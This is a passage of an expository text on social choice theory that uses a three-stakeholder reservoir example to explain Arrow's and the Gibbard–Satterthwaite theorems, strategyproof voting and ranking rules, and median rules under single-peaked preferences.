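The choice of aim matters less if someone can find a plan that does well under all of them. On the scale with a common zero, the steady release with a short spring pulse would be worth 8 to the City, 12 to the Farms and 7 to the Fishery. Its total is 27, its lowest utility is 7 and its product is 672, so it ranks first under all three aims. An operator whose stakeholders can't agree on an aim may do better to look for such a plan before trying to settle the argument.

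### What the agent loses by giving up a condition

An agent that relies on rankings must give up at least one of Arrow's conditions. Relaxing collective ordering gains little. Suppose the collective ranking must still put x strictly above z whenever it puts x strictly above y and y strictly above z, but "equally good" need not carry over in the same way. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules this adds are oligarchies in which each member has a veto. One plan ranks above another if all the oligarchs strictly prefer it, and never if any of them strictly prefers the other. If the City, the Farms and the Fishery are all oligarchs, the three reservoir plans count as equally good, so the operator has no guidance on which to choose.

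An agent that gives up unrestricted domain has to rely on prior knowledge of what people want. For example, if plans differ only in water level, the number of stakeholders is odd, and each stakeholder likes a level less the further it is from their ideal, majority voting never produces a cycle. If the stakeholders' preferences don't fit this pattern, the agent isn't guaranteed an answer.

Without unanimity, the operator could use one fixed ranking of the plans, which meets the other four conditions but ignores the stakeholders. A more respectable reason to give up unanimity is that it can conflict with individual rights. *Aggregation* illustrates this with Sen's example of two people, Prude and Lewd, and a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would next prefer to read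 it himself. If each has the right to decide whether he reads the book, nobody reading it must rank above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it must rank above nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so unanimity completes a cycle. An agent that drops unanimity to protect such rights may have to pick an outcome that every stakeholder likes less than another available one.

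Making the City a dictator would simplify the operator's work, because it could follow one ranking every season, without cycles and without comparing anyone's utilities. But the operator would then hold the water back every season, however much the Farms and the Fishery lost, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to all three.

Giving up independence makes the Borda count available, but stakeholders then have to rank every plan, and whoever draws up the list gains influence over the result. Stakeholders may also gain by misreporting their rankings. In return, the agent can consider fairness in ways that independence rules out. The economist Marc Fleurbaey imagines that Ann has ten apples and two oranges while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and asks whether it would be better to move one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. Ann always wants the transfer and Bob never does, so under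 independence the answer has to be the same whatever their tastes in fruit. But their tastes determine whether either would rather have the other's basket. The transfer may create envy if neither envies the other now, or remove it if Ann envies Bob. To find out, the agent must ask what they think of swapping baskets, even though a swap is not one of the options being compared. Fleurbaey therefore recommends a weaker condition, under which the ranking of two options may also depend on which other options each person finds exactly as good as one of them.

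## Checking whether anyone gains by misreporting

Whatever aim the operator chooses, it has to work from what the stakeholders report. Under plurality voting, each stakeholder names one plan, and the plan with the most votes wins. Suppose that in the reservoir example the operator breaks ties in favor of holding the water back, then steady release, then the flood pulse. If everyone votes honestly, each plan gets one vote, so the operator holds the water back, which is the worst plan for the Farms. If the Farms vote for the flood pulse instead, it wins by two votes to one, and the Farms get a plan worth 5 to them instead of 0.

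A different tie-breaking order only changes who has a reason to lie. If the steady release wins ties, the Fishery can vote for hold and get that instead, which it prefers to the steady release. If the flood pulse wins ties, the City can likewise vote for the steady release and get it.

Asking for full rankings doesn't help either. Under the Borda count, honest rankings give every plan 3 points, and hold wins the tie-break. If the Farms move the flood pulse to the top of their ranking, the flood pulse wins with 4 points, against 3 for hold and 2 for the steady release. Suppose instead that the operator runs a majority vote between hold and the steady release, then another between the winner and the flood pulse. If everyone votes honestly, the flood pulse wins, which is the City's worst outcome. If the City votes for the steady release in the first round, that plan wins both rounds.

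### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured that voting procedures in general have this weakness. Two people then proved it independently: the philosopher Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*. Their theorem concerns any decision rule for a finite number of stakeholders that meets three conditions:

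- The rule is deterministic. It always picks exactly one plan, and chance plays no part.
- At least three plans are attainable, meaning that for each of them there is some profile at which the rule picks it.
- Each stakeholder may rank the plans in any order.

If such a rule is strategyproof, it is dictatorial. There is one stakeholder whose favourite among the attainable plans always wins.

The theorem no longer holds if any one of these conditions is dropped. With only two attainable plans, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the plan you like less can only help it win. A rule that releases water only if two-thirds of the stakeholders ask for it is also strategyproof. An operator could cut its list to two plans before consulting the stakeholders. But if it uses their reports to choose the two finalists, three or more plans are attainable and the theorem applies again. Drawing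 a stakeholder by lot and carrying out its favourite plan is strategyproof too, but it breaks the first condition. The third condition fails when the operator already knows something about the shape of the stakeholders' preferences.

Only attainable plans count toward the theorem's minimum of three. If the operator lists forty plans but its rule only ever picks three of them, the theorem still applies.

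### Why only a dictatorship is left

Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a short proof for any number of plans and stakeholders. The version below is for the reservoir's three plans and three stakeholders, and assumes a strategyproof rule under which each plan can be chosen.

Step 1 shows that the rule is *monotonic*, meaning that it keeps its choice as long as no stakeholder moves another plan from below the chosen one to above it. Suppose the rule picks hold, the City then changes its ranking without moving any plan from below hold to above it, and the choice changes to the flood pulse. A City whose true ranking was the old one could then get the flood pulse by reporting the new one, so strategyproofness requires the old ranking to put hold above the flood pulse. The new ranking must also put hold above the flood pulse, because the City moved no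 plan from below hold to above it. But then a City whose true ranking was the new one could get hold, which it prefers, by reporting the old one. This contradicts strategyproofness, so the choice cannot change to the flood pulse. The same reasoning excludes a change to the steady release. If several stakeholders change their rankings, the argument applies to each in turn.

Step 2 derives unanimity. Hold is attainable, so the rule picks it at some profile. If everyone moves hold to first place, it does not fall below any plan it was ranked above, so the rule still picks it. The stakeholders can then reorder the plans below hold without affecting the choice. The rule therefore picks hold whenever everyone ranks it first, and the same argument applies to the other two plans.

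Step 3 finds a stakeholder whose change of ranking changes the choice. At first, everyone ranks hold first, the steady release second and the flood pulse last, so the rule picks hold. The City then raises the flood pulse one place at a time until it is first, then the Farms do the same, and then the Fishery. While the flood pulse stays below hold in the ranking being changed, hold stays above every option it was above before, so it remains the choice. When the flood pulse passes hold, the choice either stays the same or becomes the flood pulse. It can't become the steady release, because undoing the move would leave the steady release above every option it was above, so the rule would already have picked it before the move. By the end, everyone ranks the flood pulse first and the rule picks it, so one stakeholder's move must have changed the choice from hold to the flood pulse. Suppose it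 was the Farms'. The first two rows of this table show the profiles just before and just after that move, and Step 4 fills in the other rows.

| Profile | City | Farms | Fishery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flood, hold, steady | hold, flood, steady | hold, steady, flood | hold |
| 2 | flood, hold, steady | flood, hold, steady | hold, steady, flood | flood |
| 3 | flood, steady, hold | flood, hold, steady | steady, hold, flood | flood |
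| 4 | flood, steady, hold | hold, flood, steady | steady, hold, flood | hold |
| 5 | steady, flood, hold | hold, steady, flood | steady, hold, flood | hold |
| 6 | steady, flood, hold | hold, steady, flood | steady, flood, hold | hold |

Step 4 weakens the support for hold until only the Farms are left behind it.

- *Profile 3.* The City and the Fishery each lower hold by one place. The flood pulse loses no ground compared with profile 2, so it remains the choice.
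- *Profile 4.* The Farms put hold back above the flood pulse. If the rule picked the steady release here, it would have to pick it in profile 3 as well, where it stands equally well. If it picked the flood pulse here, it would have to pick it in profile 1, because the flood pulse loses no ground between the two profiles. Only hold is left.
- *Profile 5.* The City and the Farms each swap the steady release and the flood pulse. Hold keeps its position against both, so it remains the choice.
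- *Profile 6.* The Fishery moves hold to last place. The rule can't pick the steady release, which stands no better than in profile 5. Nor can it pick the flood pulse. All three stakeholders rank the steady release above the flood pulse, so they could all move the steady release to first place without costing the flood pulse any ground. The rule would then pick the flood pulse although everyone ranked the steady release first, which violates unanimity. The choice is still hold.

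In profile 6, the City and the Fishery both rank hold last, but the rule picks it because the Farms rank it first. Any other profile in which the Farms rank hold first gives hold at least as much support, so by monotonicity the rule picks hold there too.

Step 5 extends this to the other plans. The same argument shows that for each plan there is a stakeholder who gets it whenever that stakeholder ranks it first. This must be the same stakeholder for every plan. If the Farms could always get hold and the City could always get the flood pulse, the rule would have to pick both plans when each stakeholder ranked its own first, but it can pick only one.

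The proof can leave out any plan that the rule never picks because, by Step 1, everyone can move such a plan to the bottom of their ranking without changing the outcome.

### The link to Arrow's theorem

Gibbard's original proof used Arrow's theorem, by turning a strategyproof decision rule into a ranking rule. The ranking rule compares hold with the steady release by moving both plans to the top of each stakeholder's ranking, without changing their order, and ranking higher whichever one the decision rule then picks. By monotonicity, the result depends only on how each stakeholder orders the two plans, so the ranking rule satisfies Arrow's independence condition. It inherits unanimity from the decision rule in the same way.

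The comparisons can't form a cycle either. With three plans, the one that the rule picks from the original rankings beats both others, because it doesn't fall below any plan it was ranked above when everyone moves it and another plan to the top. With more than three plans, the same reasoning applies to any three after everyone moves those three to the top. Gibbard's construction therefore satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except perhaps non-dictatorship, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator. The decision rule picks the plan at the top of this collective ranking, which is the dictator's favourite.

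Satterthwaite showed that the connection runs in both directions, so that strategyproof decision rules correspond to ranking rules that meet Arrow's other conditions. He used this correspondence to give a new proof of Arrow's theorem. In 1977 he and Eitan Muller separated the part of the argument about lying from the rest. By the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, a monotonic and unanimous decision rule with at least three plans is dictatorial. Steps 3 to 5 above prove this without mentioning misreporting.

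Reny prints the proofs of the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem and Arrow's theorem in two columns, and they match almost line for line. Where the Muller–Satterthwaite proof has the rule picking "hold", Arrow's has "hold" at the top of the collective ranking, and it uses independence in place of monotonicity. Reny concludes that the two theorems have the same logical basis. Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò, in *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root*, derive both theorems, with some qualifications, from a single principle. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, formalized two of Geanakoplos's proofs of Arrow's theorem for a computer to check, derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from them and discussed gaps he had found in published arguments.

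An operator can avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem by giving up independence. But a decision rule that gives up monotonicity is not strategyproof. Under the Borda count, for example, the Farms gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Other kinds of ballot, and negotiation

Besides rankings, the operator might ask for scores or approvals, give stakeholders points to spend, or hold several rounds of talks. Gibbard's main theorem covers all of these procedures. He described a procedure as a *game form*, in which each stakeholder i chooses a strategy sᵢ from some list and a function g turns the strategies into a plan. A game form is a game without the players' preferences. In a negotiation, a strategy specifies what to offer and accept in every situation that might arise, so even a procedure with many rounds reduces to a single function g.

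In some of these procedures, it is unclear what counts as an honest report. Under approval voting, each stakeholder approves as many plans as it likes, and the plan with the most approvals wins. Suppose the Fishery approves only the flood pulse, and the operator breaks ties in the same order as before. If the City approves only hold, the Farms should approve both the steady release and the flood pulse, because if they approve only the steady release, all three plans tie and hold wins. If the City submits a blank ballot, the Farms should approve only the steady release, which then wins a tie with the flood pulse. Neither ballot misrepresents the Farms' ranking, but the Farms have to guess what the City will do to choose the better one.

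A strategy is *dominant* if it serves a stakeholder at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. Gibbard calls a game form *straightforward* if every stakeholder has a dominant strategy for each preference it might hold. He proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial, meaning that one stakeholder can force any of those outcomes by choosing a suitable strategy.

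Suppose the operator offers to play on the stakeholders' behalf. It collects their rankings, works out a dominant strategy σᵢ(Pᵢ) for each stakeholder i with ranking Pᵢ, and applies g to those strategies. In *Allan Gibbard*, a presentation of the 1973 paper, Vlek writes the combined rule as v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)). Under v, the Farms can't gain from a false ranking, because it could only make the operator play a different strategy for them, and no other strategy does better than a dominant one.

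Every outcome of g is also attainable under v. Suppose some combination of strategies in g leads to the flood pulse, and everybody ranks the flood pulse first. If the stakeholders switch to their dominant strategies one at a time, no switch can leave the stakeholder who makes it worse off, so the outcome remains the flood pulse. If g has three possible outcomes, v is a strategyproof rule with three attainable plans, so it has a dictator by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The same switching argument shows that the dictator can force any outcome of g.

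Economists call the idea behind v the *revelation principle*. If a procedure achieves some result when stakeholders play dominant strategies, the agent can achieve the same result by asking for their preferences under a rule that gives them no reason to lie. So if no acceptable rule of this kind exists, a more complicated ballot or bargaining procedure won't produce acceptable results in dominant strategies either. A version of the principle also holds for the weaker standard of Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires only that honesty be best on average.

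Maskin's game for Alice and Bob did not give both players dominant strategies, since Alice's best move in state 1 depended on Bob's. Such games rely on a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Reny credits Maskin with pointing out that a decision rule must be monotonic if every equilibrium of a game has to lead to the plan the rule prescribes. By the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, a unanimous and monotonic rule is dictatorial when there are at least three plans and people may rank them in any order. The energy authority could avoid this because it had only two states to consider, but a reservoir operator that must be ready for any rankings doesn't have that advantage, even if its stakeholders know one another's preferences perfectly.

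### Rules that return several plans

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that always name a single winner, which *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* calls "resolute". An operator might prefer a rule that can declare a tie and leave the final choice for later. Whether a stakeholder gains by misreporting then depends on how they compare sets of tied plans. An optimist judges a set by its best plan, and a pessimist by its worst.

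John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz proved that letting a rule return several winners helps little. Suppose there are at least three plans and each is the sole winner in some profile. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by misreporting, then there is a stakeholder whose favourite is always among the winners. If the rule also treats all stakeholders alike, every stakeholder's favourite is always among the winners. For the reservoir, such a rule would return all three plans, which would not help the operator choose between them.

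### When the result is a ranking

A ranking contains more information than a single winner, and a stakeholder whose favourite plan loses might still care about the rest of the order. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) investigated whether this allows honest reporting.

He assumes that stakeholders want the collective ranking to be as close as possible to their own. He measures closeness by the *Kemeny distance*, the number of pairs of plans that two rankings put in opposite orders. The Farms rank the steady release first, the flood pulse second and hold last. A ranking with hold first, the steady release second and the flood pulse last is at distance 2 from theirs, because it puts hold above both other plans. A ranking rule is strategyproof in this sense if no stakeholder can bring the result closer to its true ranking by reporting a different one.

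The best-known rule based on this distance is the Kemeny rule, which returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Lederer gives an example with four plans, a to d, and five stakeholders, who rank them abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The rule returns dabc, at a total distance of 3 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 13. This is at distance 4 from the fourth stakeholder's true ranking, bcda. If that stakeholder reports cbda instead, the total for dabc rises to 14, and the rule returns cdab, whose total is 13. The stakeholder gains by misreporting, because cdab is only at distance 3 from bcda.

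Lederer's main theorem extends this to a very large class of rules. It assumes that the rule is *anonymous*, meaning that it doesn't matter who submitted which ranking, and that it meets Arrow's unanimity condition. No anonymous and unanimous ranking rule is strategyproof if there are

- at least five plans and an even number of stakeholders, or
- four plans and a number of stakeholders that is a multiple of four.

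The theorem is narrower than the paper's abstract, which gives the result for four or more plans without restricting the number of stakeholders. Computer searches found rules that meet all three requirements for four plans with three or five stakeholders. So if someone proposes a fourth plan for the reservoir, the theorem doesn't cover its three stakeholders, but it would if a hydropower company joined them as a fourth. For at least five plans and an odd number of stakeholders (three or more), Lederer rules out strategyproofness only for anonymous rules that meet a stronger version of unanimity. This version requires x to come above y whenever all stakeholders but one prefer x to y.

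Lederer also proves a result about majority-consistent rules, which return the majority's ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form one without ties or cycles. He shows by hand that no such rule is strategyproof for four or more plans and nine stakeholders, or for most larger numbers of stakeholders. His proof uses two nine-stakeholder profiles that differ only in one stakeholder's report, which is dbac in the first and dbca in the second. By looking at profiles that differ from these in one report, he shows that a strategyproof, majority-consistent rule would have to return adcb for the first and dcba for the second. But a stakeholder whose true ranking is dbac is at distance 3 from adcb and only 2 from dcba, so it gains by reporting dbca. With exactly four plans, a computer proof extends this result to any group of three or more stakeholders. The reservoir's stakeholders may therefore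 find a strategyproof rule for four plans, but it will sometimes return a different ranking from the majority's, even when the pairwise majorities have no ties or cycles.

#### The computer proof

To prove the main theorem, Lederer turned the question into a logic problem. With five plans, there are 120 possible rankings, so two stakeholders can produce 120 × 120 = 14,400 profiles. A rule must assign one of the 120 rankings to each profile. For every profile and every ranking that unanimity allows for it, he introduced a variable that is true if the rule returns that ranking for that profile. Anonymity reduces the number of variables, because two profiles that differ only in who reported which ranking count as one.

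He then added two kinds of constraint. The first requires exactly one variable to be true for each profile. The second applies to any two profiles that differ in one stakeholder's report, and requires that the two chosen rankings not let that stakeholder gain by switching from a true report to a false one. The resulting formula has 227,880 variables and 59,445,060 clauses. A SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make such a formula true, showed in less than a minute that there is none. A second formula, for four plans and four stakeholders, cannot be made true either.

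Lederer extended these two cases by induction. If a suitable rule existed for six plans and two stakeholders, the operator could turn it into a suitable rule for five plans by adding a dummy plan at the bottom of both rankings, applying the rule and deleting the dummy from the result. But the computer has excluded any such rule for five plans. Similarly, the operator could turn a rule for four stakeholders into a rule for two by counting each report twice.

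It is hard to know whether to trust a proof of this kind. Lederer extracted a readable version for five plans and two stakeholders, but it takes more than 20 pages, covers about 200 profiles and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times. He could not produce a readable proof for four plans and four stakeholders, a case that involves thousands of profiles. Manuel Eberl, who worked with him on an earlier version of the paper, therefore verified the whole theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every deduction in a formal proof. A reader who trusts Isabelle only has to confirm that the formal definitions of the conditions match the intended ones.

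#### Exceptions, and the choice of distance

With three plans or fewer, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof as long as it breaks ties suitably. This result applies to the reservoir as long as it has only three plans, but the operator should be careful about relying on it. Honest reports lead to a tie between the three stakeholders' own rankings, each at a total distance of 4 from the reports. Suppose the operator breaks the tie in favour of the ranking hold, steady release, flood pulse. If the Farms falsely put the flood pulse first and the steady release second, the result becomes flood pulse, hold, steady release. Both results are at distance 2 from the Farms' true ranking, so the Farms gain nothing by Lederer's measure. But the first plan has changed from hold to the flood pulse. If the operator normally carries out the first plan and needs the others only in an emergency, the Farms have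 gained 5 points.

The Kemeny distance gives a swap at the bottom of a ranking the same weight as a swap at the top. At the other extreme, a stakeholder cares only about which plan comes first, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Lederer leaves open whether some weights between these extremes would allow an attractive strategyproof rule.

Unlike Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, his also leaves room for unanimous, strategyproof rules that are not dictatorial. Other researchers have constructed such ranking rules, though the rules do not treat all stakeholders alike. The Kemeny rule meets a weaker standard for any number of plans. A stakeholder who misreports can never produce a ranking on a direct path of swaps from the honest result to their true ranking, although they may produce a closer ranking that is off that path.

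#### How large the gain can be

If every acceptable rule gives somebody a reason to lie, the operator could still prefer one under which lying gains little. Finding a profitable lie takes effort and information about the other reports, so a small gain may not be worth the trouble. Lederer measures the gain by the *incentive ratio*. He takes a stakeholder's utility to be the number of pairs of plans that the result puts in the same order as its true ranking. With m plans, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so this is the highest possible utility. The incentive ratio is the largest value, over all profiles with any number of stakeholders, of

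utility after the best lie ÷ utility after an honest report.

A ratio of 1 means the rule is strategyproof. If a stakeholder with a utility of 0 can gain anything by lying, the ratio is infinite.

| Rule | Incentive ratio | With ten plans |
|---|---|---|
| Positional scoring rules, such as plurality and the Borda count (m ≥ 3) | unbounded | unbounded |
| Kemeny rule (m ≥ 4) | from m(m − 1)/2 − m to m(m − 1)/2 | 35 to 45 |
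| Other distance scoring rules (m ≥ 3) | m(m − 1)/2 | 45 |
| Minimal Compromise rule (m ≥ 4) | m − 2 | 8 |

Positional scoring rules give each plan points according to its place in each ranking. Suppose six stakeholders report the six possible rankings of the reservoir's plans, one each. Under the Borda count, every plan gets 6 points, and the operator's tie-breaking order produces hold, steady release, flood pulse. One stakeholder's ranking is the reverse of this, so that stakeholder's utility is 0. By swapping its top two plans, it gives the steady release 7 points and the flood pulse 5. The steady release now ranks above hold, as the stakeholder wanted, and the stakeholder's utility rises to 1. The ratio is infinite, although the stakeholder has gained only one pair out of three. Lederer shows that with more plans, a stakeholder can go from 0 to about m²/4 pairs under the Borda count and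 similar rules, which is more than half of the total. Under plurality, a lie adds at most m − 2 pairs.

Distance scoring rules generalize the Kemeny rule by giving each distance a penalty, such as its square, that grows at least in proportion to the distance. A stakeholder at utility 0 can't gain by misreporting under these rules, but one that agrees with the result on a single pair can sometimes get its whole ranking by misreporting, or nearly all of it under the Kemeny rule.

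The Minimal Compromise rule orders plans by the worst position that any stakeholder gives them. Its ratio of m − 2 is the lowest possible for a unanimous rule that scores plans only by how many stakeholders put them in each position. But the rule ignores almost everything in the reports. In the reservoir example, each plan is last in somebody's ranking, so all three tie and the tie-breaking order decides the result.

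These ratios hold for any number of stakeholders, but tighter bounds are possible for small groups. Lederer points to another rule, Proportional Sequential Borda, which guarantees each of n stakeholders at least 1/n of all pairs of plans, rounded down. With three stakeholders and ten plans, an honest stakeholder is guaranteed 15 of the 45 pairs, so lying can at most triple its utility.

### What the theorem leaves open

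The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that someone can gain by lying in at least one profile, but it doesn't establish how common such profiles are. Under plurality with the reservoir's tie-breaking order, 36 of the 216 possible profiles are like this. In all 36, the three stakeholders have different favourites, because a plan with two votes wins whatever the third stakeholder does.

Stakeholders may not find a lie that would help them, or may not dare to use it. The Farms gain by voting for the flood pulse if the City votes for hold. But if the City unexpectedly votes for the steady release, the same vote gives the Farms the flood pulse when an honest vote would have given them their favourite. They need to be fairly sure of the City's vote before they take that risk.

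A lie may not be harmful overall. Under plurality, the Farms' lie moves the operator from hold to the flood pulse, and the total of the original scores rises from 14 to 15. The City loses 10 points, the Farms gain 5 and the Fishery gains 6. Under the highest-total rule, by contrast, the Fishery's lie lowers the total from 16 to 14. The theorem does not distinguish between manipulable rules, so an operator comparing two of them also needs to know what happens when people lie under each.

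The proof also does not cover stakeholders whose preferences follow a known pattern. It depends on profiles in which the City ranks the steady release first and hold last, or in which the Fishery ranks the flood pulse below everything else. If the operator has good reason to believe that such rankings never occur, the proof may fail where it uses them. For instance, when the plans are water levels and preferences are single-peaked, the operator can choose the middle one of the stakeholders' ideal levels, and no one can gain by misreporting.

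## Using the structure of the resource

A rule for a shared resource rarely has to handle every possible ranking, because facts about the resource make some rankings implausible. Suppose the operator has decided on a short spring release and only has to choose its size, from 0 (gates closed) to 100 (gates fully open). The City's ideal is 20, the Farms' is 30 and the Fishery's is 70. The Fishery is unlikely to prefer 30 to 50, since both are below its ideal and 30 is further from it.

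*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) defines a preference as *single-peaked* if the stakeholder has one favourite level, the peak, and prefers level y to level z whenever y lies between the peak and z. The definition doesn't compare levels on opposite sides of the peak, so a fishery with a peak at 70 may prefer 50 to 80 or 80 to 50.

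### The mean and the median

If the operator uses the mean of the reported ideals, stakeholders can gain by exaggerating. Honest reports give a mean of 40. If the Fishery reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 50, which is 20 short of its ideal rather than 30. The City and the Farms can respond by reporting 0, which lowers the mean to 33.3. Nobody can then gain by changing their report, and the operator has learned only who wants more water than 33.3 and who wants less.

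The median of the honest reports is 30, and it stays at 30 if the Fishery reports 100. To see why the median is strategyproof, suppose an odd number of stakeholders report, and the median is m when a stakeholder whose ideal is below m reports honestly. If that stakeholder instead reports another level below m, the median doesn't move. If it reports m or more, the median either stays at m or rises further above the stakeholder's ideal. The same argument works in reverse for a stakeholder whose ideal is above m, and one whose ideal is exactly m already has what it wants.

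The median rule also prevents any group of stakeholders from misreporting in a way that makes every member better off. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, call this property group strategyproofness. To raise the outcome above the true median m, at least one stakeholder whose ideal is m or lower has to report something higher than m, and that stakeholder ends up worse off. With an even number of stakeholders, the rule remains group strategyproof if the operator always takes the lower of the two middle reports.

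According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Duncan Black was the first to discuss single-peaked preferences, in 1948, and showed that the median also wins a majority vote against any other level. If someone proposes 25 instead of 30, the Farms and the Fishery vote against it. If someone proposes 35, the City and the Farms vote against it.

The median also minimizes the total distance between the chosen level and the stakeholders' ideals. At the median of 30, the distances are 10, 0 and 40, for a total of 50, compared with 60 at the mean. If every stakeholder loses one point of utility per unit of distance, the median therefore maximizes total welfare. But it doesn't account for differences in how much stakeholders care. If the Fishery lost three points per unit and the others one, the total loss would be 130 at the median and 90 at the Fishery's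 ideal of 70.

### Adding fixed votes

There are other rules of this kind besides the median. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules under which each stakeholder reports only its peak. In Jennings and colleagues' version of his theorem, a rule for n stakeholders is strategyproof and treats them all alike exactly when it takes the median of their n reports and n + 1 fixed votes, which Moulin called phantom voters. If the operator wants every level to be attainable, one fixed vote must be at 0 and another at 100. Those two cancel out, which leaves an operator with three stakeholders two fixed votes to place.

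| The two fixed votes | Result for ideals of 20, 30 and 70 | How the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 20 | picks the lowest ideal |
| 0 and 100 | 30 | picks the ordinary median |
| 33.3 and 66.7 | 33.3 | spreads the fixed votes evenly |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | leaves 50 only if all three ideals lie on the same side of it |
| 100 and 100 | 70 | picks the highest ideal |

Two votes at 50 protect that level as the default. If all three stakeholders want more than 50, the release rises only to the lowest of their ideals. This rule suits an operator that considers 50 safe and wants broad agreement before departing from it. In the example, however, the rule overrides the City and the Farms, who would both prefer 30.

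Spreading the fixed votes evenly makes the rule *proportional*. If one stakeholder in three wants 100 and the other two want 0, the release is 33.3. Jennings and colleagues show that no other strategyproof rule has this property for groups of every size. They also describe the rule in a way that would stay the same if a hydropower company joined the group. The operator picks the highest level y such that at least y% of the stakeholders want y or more. For ideals of 20, 30 and 70, this gives 33.3, the same release that the mean reached after everyone had exaggerated, but the stakeholders can now report their ideals honestly.

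Every rule in the table chooses a Pareto-efficient level. The result always lies between the lowest and highest ideals, so any change would move the release further from somebody's ideal. A rule can lose this property if the operator restricts its range. If all four fixed votes are between 40 and 60, for example, the release never falls below 40, even if everyone wants 20. The operator may have a good reason for such a limit, such as a legal minimum flow, but the rule is then no longer Pareto efficient over the full scale.

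Moulin also described the strategyproof rules that treat stakeholders differently. The operator assigns each group S of stakeholders a level β_S, the most that the group can secure without anyone else's support. The result is the highest value, over all groups, of

min(β_S, lowest ideal in S).

Suppose the City and either of the others can together secure any level, the Farms and the Fishery can secure at most 40 without the City, and nobody can secure anything alone. If the Farms' ideal were 60, the ordinary median would also be 60. This rule would stop at 40, because the City wants only 20. An operator with a special duty to supply drinking water could use this rule to protect the City without making it a dictator.

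Knowing more about preferences allows still more rules. Suppose the gates vibrate dangerously at any setting between 45 and 55, so the operator takes the median and moves it to the nearer edge of that gap. If the median is one stakeholder's ideal of 48, the operator sets the gates to 45. That stakeholder would prefer 55 if it minded having too little water much more than too much, and it might get 55 by reporting 52. If stakeholders always prefer whichever of two levels is nearer their ideal, they have no reason to misreport in this way. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) characterizes the rules with jumps of this kind that are strategyproof when preferences are symmetric around the peak.

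### Protecting the worst-off

The median of 30 is 40 away from the Fishery's ideal. An operator that wants to protect the worst-off might instead minimize the largest distance, assuming that a unit of distance matters equally to everyone. The best level is then 45, which is halfway between the lowest ideal (the City's) and the highest (the Fishery's), and 25 away from each. But the Fishery could move the midpoint to 60 by reporting an ideal of 100.

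Procaccia and Tennenholtz asked how close a strategyproof rule can come to this aim without payments. Any level between the lowest and highest ideals gives a maximum distance at most twice the smallest possible, so the median has an approximation factor of 2. In the example, the median's maximum distance is 40, which is 1.6 times the smallest possible, 25. With ideals of 20, 20 and 70, the median is 20, and the Fishery's ideal is 50 away, twice the best possible maximum of 25.

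No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a maximum distance less than 2 times the best possible one. Suppose two stakeholders have ideals of 0 and 100, and the rule picks 60. (The argument works for any result of 50 or more, and its mirror image covers lower results.) Now suppose the second stakeholder's ideal is 60 instead. The best possible maximum distance is 30, so a rule with a factor below 2 has to pick a level strictly between 0 and 60. But the second stakeholder could then report 100 and get exactly 60, so the rule isn't strategyproof. Adding a third stakeholder with an ideal of 50 doesn't change the argument.

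A lottery can reduce the factor to 3/2. The operator chooses the lowest reported ideal with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and their midpoint with probability 1/2. In the example, the maximum distance is 50 at 20, 50 at 70 and 25 at 45, so the expected maximum distance is 37.5. If the Fishery reports 100 instead of 70, the midpoint moves from 45 to 60, which is 15 closer to its ideal, but the highest reported ideal is now 30 too high. The midpoint is twice as likely to be chosen, so the gain and loss cancel out and the Fishery's expected distance remains 25. This depends on stakeholders judging a lottery by expected distance. If the Fishery's loss grew with the square of the distance, it would gain by exaggerating, because missing by 25 half the time would add more to its expected loss than missing by 10 half the time and by 30 a quarter of the time.

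No strategyproof lottery does better. Suppose two stakeholders have ideals of 0 and 50. Their distances from any level add up to at least 50, so at least one of them has an expected distance of 25 or more. Say it is the one at 50. If that stakeholder reported 100 instead, the result's expected distance from 50 would still have to be at least 25, or the stakeholder would gain by lying. The lottery receives the same reports when the true ideals are 0 and 100. In that case, the larger of the two distances is always 50 plus the result's distance from 50, so it averages at least 75, whereas the midpoint would make it 50.

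These guarantees are for a single level. Suppose the operator must site two pumping stations along a canal, and each user cares only about the distance to the nearer one. The users are at 0, 40 and 100. The total distance is smallest if one station serves the users at 0 and 40 and the other stands at 100. If a station shared by two users goes to the lower one's location, the user at 40 has to travel 40. If that user reports 55, the operator groups them with the user at 100. The stations then go to 0 and 55, and the user travels 15. Placing each station at the median of its group doesn't prevent this, because the reports also determine the groups. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that with many users, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a total distance much below 3/2 of the minimum.

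### Deciding several issues

An operator often has more than one decision to make. Suppose it can build any combination of a pipeline for the City, a lining for the Farms' canal and a fish ladder for the Fishery. These three yes-or-no decisions produce eight possible packages. Because there are more than two packages, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies if stakeholders may rank them in any order.

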